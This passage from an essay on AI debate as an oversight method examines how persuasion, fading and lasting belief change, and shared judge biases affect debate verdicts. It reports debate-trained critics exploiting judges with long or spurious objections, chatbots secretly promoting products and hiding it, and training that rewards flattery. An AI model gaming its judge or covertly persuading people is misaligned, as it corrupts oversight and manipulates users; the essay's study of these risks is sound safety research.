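Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy also rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead systems to exploit the judge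 unless developers restrict the players. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran similar training in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Momentary persuasion is most dangerous in training when the same trick works repeatedly. One mistaken verdict does little harm, and the errors a judge makes when she is tired one afternoon will mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. But the systems learn to exploit a weakness that biases every verdict in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers.

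A human judge's mistake could also spread to debates that no person has read. Irving and colleagues expect human time to be too expensive for every debate, so they suggest training another model to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. Once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate. A belief that a judge held for ten minutes could therefore influence the system's answers to other people a year later. Developers could correct the system with further training, but not if the new verdicts contained the same error.

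When a verdict settles a decision, the damage from a wrong verdict depends on whether someone can reverse the decision. One of Irving and colleagues' example questions is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve. If the employer turns her down and hires someone else, it hardly matters to Eve if the judge changes their mind a week later.

### When an opponent can reply

The 12.9-point figure comes from conversations in which nobody argued for the other side, as in most persuasion experiments with language models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chatbots argued for immigration or against the minimum wage without an opponent. Such studies probably overstate how far a debate would move a judge, because in Chong and Druckman's experiments, opposing arguments tended to cancel out when people heard them together.

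Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate between two AIs with advice from one. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In 448 sessions, they then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers. In another 448, they questioned a single copy, which argued for the right answer about half the time. After each session, which took about 11 minutes, the judges answered again.

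Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after sessions with one adviser. This comparison unfairly favours debate because a judge with a single adviser often hears only the wrong side, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*.

Switching rates are more informative when they include only judges who heard a case against their first answer. The debate figures in this table follow from the accuracy and switching rates that Rahman and colleagues report.

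| Judge's first answer | Switched after hearing only the opposing side | Switched after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong | 75% | 45% |

Adding an opponent reduced misleading persuasion by about 70 percent and correct persuasion by only 40 percent, as one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The difference may be smaller in other settings, because both debaters here had reference sources to quote and neither had been trained to win. Even after debates, 30 percent of judges' verdicts were wrong.

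*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and each participant judged one debate. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among participants who heard from only one adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

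The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Guessing between two statements gives 50 percent on average, so the main group had most likely been unlucky at first and would have improved somewhat even without a debate. Two other groups also judged a debate on statements they had already assessed, and they began close to 50 percent. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a gain of 10 points. This is a useful improvement, but judges still chose the false statement in about two debates out of five.

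The results were worse when language models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on legal decisions, suggests a possible reason. A model can be swayed by a one-sided argument without being able to evaluate it, but it has to identify the better of two competing arguments to benefit from them.

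All of these questions have a correct answer. There is much less evidence on how people judge AI debates about values. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), six people watched AI systems debate 20 social issues in the form of Japanese rap battles. Their stance changed in 63 of 120 cases, mostly by one step, and complete reversals were rare. The study is too small to generalise from. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also used subjective questions, but its judges were language models playing people with assigned opinions. Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because a change of opinion would not show improved judgement.

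### Judging an argument without believing it

A judge can decide that one side argued better and still doubt its answer. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, although the verdict may then leave the original question unanswered. They also want a single exposed flaw to be enough to lose a debate. A judge who follows these rules might rule against the debater who recommended Bali for lying about the passport, but still decide to go there.

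If judges could keep their own beliefs about the answer separate from their verdict on the debate, the size of a change in belief would be a poor guide to the verdict. Irving and colleagues doubt that judges always can, and expect that someone who finds one point moving may go on believing it after the opponent has shown that another was misleading. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, judges chose the answer they thought was correct, so their verdict matched their belief. Verdicts can also depart from the arguments when judges defer to an AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who think an AI knows more than they do are likely to defer to it too readily.

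Even when a verdict simply reports the judge's belief, a shift in that belief changes the verdict only if it crosses the midpoint of the rating scale. If judges are evenly split at first and their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, a 12-point shift toward one side raises that side's share of the verdicts from 50 to 66 percent.

### Asking the judge again later

Developers could change the last of the three premises most easily, by waiting a month before asking for the verdict or by asking a second time. Either option seems attractive because the judge might give a different verdict after more thought. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe current training as targeting a supervisor's "immediate, superficial" wishes. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, would ideally train AI on the answers people would give if they had unlimited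 knowledge and time to think, and had overcome their biases.

But a judge who waits a month may forget the debate rather than keep thinking about it. Suppose the honest side moves her 12 points towards its answer, the dishonest side moves her 9 points the other way, and the effects offset each other, so the honest side leads by 3 points. If 40 percent of each effect remains after a month, the effects are 4.8 and 3.6 points, and the lead is only 1.2 points.

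A judge's verdict also depends on her mood, which arguments she happened to notice and what she believed before, and the random variation these add does not shrink as the honest side's lead does. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30 points, the honest side wins 54 percent of immediate verdicts but just under 52 percent of delayed ones. For a 95 percent chance that most judges favour the honest side, developers would need about 430 judges if they asked immediately and about 2,700 if they waited.

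Delaying the verdict helps only if the effects of honest arguments fade more slowly than those of dishonest ones, by enough to make up for the fading of both.

| When the judge decides | Honest side | Dishonest side | Honest side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| After a month, both keep 40% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| After a month, honest keeps 60%, dishonest 40% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
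| After a month, honest keeps 40%, dishonest 60% | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

If the dishonest side keeps 40 percent of its effect, the honest side has to keep more than 55 percent for the delay to be worthwhile. No experiment has tested whether it would keep that much, and nobody seems to have asked the judges of an AI debate for their verdict again days or weeks later.

Rewarding whichever side the judge favours a month after the debate would also train the systems to make arguments that people remember, whether or not they are true.

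Averaging a judge's immediate answer with her answer a month later gains almost nothing. In the example where both sides keep 40 percent, the average lead is 2.1 points. If the errors in the two answers are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 30 to 21 points, so the honest side still wins about 54 percent of the time. Averaging immediate answers from two different judges keeps the lead at 3 points and raises the honest side's win rate to nearly 56 percent. If one judge makes similar errors both times, her second answer helps even less.

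Delay is more promising if someone uses the time to find new evidence. Irving and Askell suggest waiting and gathering more data before any decision that could be catastrophic. A judge who has heard a debate about the planned homeless shelter could look up crime figures for similar towns before deciding. This would be too slow for most training, which needs thousands of verdicts, but could be practical for a single important decision.

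Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss the question with each other for up to ten minutes after the debate, without new evidence, and then answer again. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Combining separate verdicts may work better. If three judges are each right 61 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about two thirds of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy was 65.3 percent. Irving and colleagues also propose majority votes, although a majority can't correct an error that most judges share.

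Developers could also discard verdicts that judges are unsure about. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all verdicts. But only 28 percent of verdicts met that standard, so developers would need more than three times as many debates to get the same number of usable verdicts. The filter might also stop working once systems trained against it, because they would earn rewards for making judges confident as well as for persuading them. Judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after talking to a single adviser became 20 points more confident in their answer, compared with about 10 points after a debate.

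## What would lasting change add to the danger?

A dishonest debater can win without changing the judge's mind for long, because the verdict stands even if the judge has forgotten the arguments a week later. Lasting change could add other dangers. It could build up over many debates, influence decisions that nobody debated, give every judge the same bias, and leave developers unsure which of a judge's values to follow. It could also affect how judges vote in elections.

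### A judge who serves many times

Training needs thousands of verdicts, so developers would probably use the same judges repeatedly. Suppose each debate pushes a judge s points in the same direction, and she keeps a fraction r of her total shift until the next debate. If x(n) is her shift right after debate n, her shift after the following debate is

x(n+1) = r × x(n) + s

Her shift grows until the amount that fades between debates equals the amount the next debate adds, which happens when the shift reaches s/(1 − r). The table shows her shift when each debate moves her 5 points.

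| Share kept between debates | After 1 debate | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 7 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 5 | 8 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 50 |

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the total shift in someone who judged one debate a month would level off near 8 points. Someone who judged every day would have much less time to forget between debates. How often someone judges could therefore matter more than how far each debate shifts them. Doubling the shift from each debate doubles the limit, but raising the share kept between debates from 40 to 90 percent multiplies it by six.

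The model also assumes that the same fraction of the shift fades in every interval, although the ten-month follow-up suggests that the loss slows down. On one of the curves that fit those results, 0.7 points of each 5-point shift would be permanent, so the total shift would grow without limit as the debates continued. After a year of monthly debates, it would be about 14.5 points.

Two other assumptions probably make these totals too high. The model lets shifts add up without limit, but a judge who already rates a policy at 80 can't move up by 50 points, and an argument she has heard ten times will move her little further. By the eighth week, three messages about climate change had no more effect than one. The model also assumes that every debate pushes in the same direction, but real debates cover different questions and have two sides. If each debate were equally likely to push either way,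 the average shift across judges would be zero. An individual judge would still typically end up 5 or 6 points from where she started if she kept 40 percent of her shift from one debate to the next, and 11 or 12 points if she kept 90 percent.

A large shift can build up only if something pushes opinions the same way in most debates. The most likely source is an assumption that both debaters share. For instance, two copies of one model might both treat AI systems as trustworthy advisers, and neither would gain by objecting. Such a slant can affect opinions without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions relative to a control group even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

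Judges may also question such assumptions less when they come from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human. Perhaps people argue less with an AI only when they don't care much about the subject. In a debate, the opponent makes many of the counterarguments that the judge would otherwise have to think of, but doesn't challenge assumptions that both debaters share.

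### Tests of repeated persuasion

Two studies have followed people through weeks of conversations with language models. In one, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. Each participant kept the same topic and the same model throughout. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their views.

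*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's conviction in their original position changed little over the four weeks. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard. If that pattern holds for judges, developers could measure candidates' trust in AI before hiring them.

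However, this is a weak test of accumulation. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep to the subject, but not to argue for a particular side, so the pushes may have been few or in different directions. The website also gave participants ready-made ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. Everyone talked to a model, so there was no control group, and people don't reliably report how much a conversation has changed them. The 770 participants were only 29 percent of those who had registered. The paper's title claims that models can persuade *only* susceptible people, which is more than a study like this can show.

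*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a much better test. Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

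| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. Its effect had less time to fade before the survey, but that can't explain a gap this large. Even if only 40 percent of the conversation's effect remained after a month, that would still be about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

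These results are reassuring about everyday chatbots. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet rarely receives an argument about economic policy, and can change the subject if one appears. Kalla concludes that experiments in which people must sit through a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies.

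A judge, however, is in much the same position as the participants in those experiments, because she has to read the arguments to the end and then give an answer. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, the stealth effect is 1 point and the effect of the open conversation is about 11. The larger figure applies to someone who has to listen, although it is too high for a debate, where an opponent replies. Kalla gave each person in the third group only one open conversation, so his experiment doesn't show what twenty would do. If each conversation moved people by 11 points and they kept 40 percent of the total shift until the next, the shift would settle at about 18 points. Nobody has tested this by having a model argue openly for the same side in repeated sessions.

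### Decisions without a debate

A lasting change can also affect decisions that were never debated. Suppose a judge hears a debate about whether one company's safety tests are reliable, and the dishonest side persuades her that they are. A month later, her manager asks whether to trust similar tests from another company. She answers from her general impression that such tests are reliable, with no opponent there to challenge it.

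For this to cause harm, the change must spread to a related question and last until that question comes up. Only the debunking experiments measured both. About a month after the conversations about Charlie Kirk's death, 12 to 19 percent of a person's change of mind also showed up in beliefs about other conspiracies. If a debate shifted a judge by 12 points and the effect spread at the same rate, she would be off by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the related question. An error that size would rarely change one person's decision, but it is not much smaller than the honest side's 3-point lead in the earlier example of delayed verdicts.

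In other cases, a change in one belief didn't spread to related views. People who gave up an antisemitic conspiracy theory did not, on average, rate Jews any more favourably. A judge's new belief about one company might likewise not affect her views on others. The debunking results also come from people who were reasoning towards the truth, and nobody has measured how far a false belief spreads to cases outside the conversation.

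A judge might also pick up habits, such as accepting a claim because it comes with a precise number, and a habit could affect far more decisions than a belief about one company. No experiment on AI debate has tested whether weeks of practice make judges better or worse at evaluating arguments.

### When all the judges lean the same way

Developers can reduce the effect of individual errors by combining many verdicts, but only if the errors go in different directions. In the earlier example, a 3-point lead gave the honest side a 95 percent chance of winning a majority on a panel of 430 judges. Suppose that every judge has already heard many debates with the same slant. If each debate shifts the judges by 5 points, and they keep 40 percent of their accumulated shift until the next debate, they all arrive with a shift of 3.3 points. If this favours the dishonest answer, the honest side is 0.3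 points behind. The panel's chance of choosing correctly falls from 95 to about 43 percent, and adding more judges lowers it further.

Judges can share a bias even if earlier debates had no lasting effect on them. If most people already prefer long answers when they start judging, replacing the panel would not help. A bias that judges acquired from earlier debates is easier to deal with, since people who have never judged don't have it. Developers could limit how many debates each person judges, and compare experienced judges with a fresh group on the same questions. They would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3.3-point difference. This comparison would be expensive, but they wouldn't need to do it often.

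Comparing fresh judges with experienced ones works only while there are people whom the system hasn't influenced. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more varied personas, warns of "manufactured consensus". If millions of people use the same few models, small nudges in how those models select and present facts could add up. Fresh judges would then have the same slant as experienced ones, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. This is more a hypothesis about the future than a finding. Even Kalla's stealth chatbot, which was meant to change people's minds, moved them by only about 1 point on the 100-point scale, so there should be enough fresh judges for now.

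### Which values should the system follow?

If a debate leaves a judge with a false belief about crime near homeless shelters, developers can check it against crime figures, but they have no such outside standard for assessing a change in her values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most methods for aligning AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does.

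In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would currently rate seeing the theories at −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate seeing more at +100. What the system should do depends on whether it follows his current preferences or his later ones.

| Whose scores count | What the system does |
|---|---|
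| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, works to keep him one |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find faults in all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they would object to, and others are so cautious that the system often shouldn't act at all. One cautious rule, which they propose themselves, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it. The two Bobs disagree about conspiracy theories, so under that rule the system has to leave Bob alone.

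Debate comes closest to the second row, because the judge decides after hearing the arguments. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. They argue that this training can reward a model for flattering people or hiding information from them.

A judge might oppose assisted dying before hearing 200 debates on medical ethics and support it afterward. If the change faded, she would return to her earlier view, and developers could treat her verdicts from the months in between as errors. If it lasted, they would have two sets of sincere verdicts and no obvious reason to prefer either. Using the earlier set would freeze her values as they were before she had thought much about the subject, but using the later set would let the debaters help choose the standard by which developers judge them.

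Even the earlier verdicts are less stable than this suggests. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the cases in each of at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and nobody tried to persuade the participants. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, most often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify how they decided, for example by considering fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

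Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes in people's choices that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but the choices alone don't show what caused a change. Likewise, if a judge reverses a tenth of her moral verdicts in two weeks, that isn't evidence that a debater influenced her. Developers would have to check whether the reversals mostly go in one direction, and whether people who heard no debates change in the same way.

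There is little evidence so far that AI can change what people value for long. In the study of moral judgements, the shifts seemed to grow over two weeks, but the study followed up only 47 people and asked about minor wrongs. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by using debate only for questions with a correct answer, which is what Irving and colleagues mainly designed it for. That restriction is harder to apply than it sounds, because a question such as whether a medicine is safe enough depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

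Some researchers want to make influence on values central to AI alignment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes Kanwal and Tran, who in 2026 redefined alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this is possible without a complete theory. They note that people help friends whose wishes change, and usually do so in ways that everyone finds acceptable.

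### When lasting change is an improvement

Bob's story would seem quite different if the numbers stayed the same but the system offered him a statistics course that he dreaded now and would later be glad he took. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story in this way can make the influence look desirable, and point out that the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is to influence people.

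How long a change lasts doesn't determine whether it was manipulation. A voter who believes a lie only on election day has still been manipulated. Someone who permanently gives up a conspiracy theory after seeing the evidence has learned something, and it would be worse if the effect faded. A judge who learns from debates to spot a misleading statistic should also keep that skill.

It makes more sense to ask how the change came about than how long it lasts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. One practical test is whether a change survives when people learn how the persuader worked. Debunking dialogues seem to pass this test, because when Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the model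 would try to change their minds, the dialogue worked about as well as it did without the warning. The data were six and a half times as likely if the warning made no difference than if it did. Persuasion based on lies failed a similar test, because the corrections Costello and colleagues gave people afterwards more than reversed its effect.

This test is less useful for values. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of what made him one, and a full explanation of how it happened might not trouble him. The same could be true of a judge whose moral views had changed, whether for better or worse.

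Developers could also try to make judges harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom saw a short general warning about AI persuasion before a language model argued with them about politics. The warning reduced how much their opinions changed. But a judge who resists all arguments equally is no more accurate, because she also resists the honest side's arguments. A warning would be useful in a debate only if it made judges resist bad arguments more than good ones. These studies can't show whether it does, because political opinions have no correct answers.

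### Persuasion outside experiments

If conversations with AI had large and lasting effects on citizens, we should see signs of them in politics by now. Tadepalli (2026) looked for such signs in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found very few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7 percent of them. Foreign propaganda has apparently done no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some got no replies from anyone else, so they had the model write replies to their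 own posts.

The election result is the weakest part of this case. The failure of an advertisement, even one made with AI, is little evidence about conversations. Any voters it persuaded in September would already have appeared in the October polls, and pollsters can misjudge an election for many other reasons. Replies to text messages are more relevant, though CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using AI mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

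Still, a campaign's effect depends heavily on getting people's attention. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Kalla's experiment, only about 360 people, or 0.4 percent of those texted, would change their answer. Simon also thinks that getting attention is the main obstacle, and that making a chatbot argue well is easy by comparison.

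People do give chatbots their attention when they want help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a catalogue of e-books and picked one to receive after the experiment. When the researchers had a chatbot secretly promote certain titles, 61.2 percent of participants chose one of them, far more than when the same titles were only displayed prominently. At most 17.9 percent noticed the promotion, and only 9.5 percent did when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide it. Few people have firm views on which e-book to pick, so this doesn't show that a chatbot could change a vote as easily. But a voter who asks a chatbot to explain an obscure ballot measure may be more like these shoppers than like the people in Kalla's experiment, whose chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up.

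Even Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point could matter if one company's chatbot pushed all its users the same way. In an evenly split referendum, a shift of that size would turn a tie into a win by 51 to 49. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the overall result would have roughly cancelled out, but a developer with a political aim could choose one direction for everyone.
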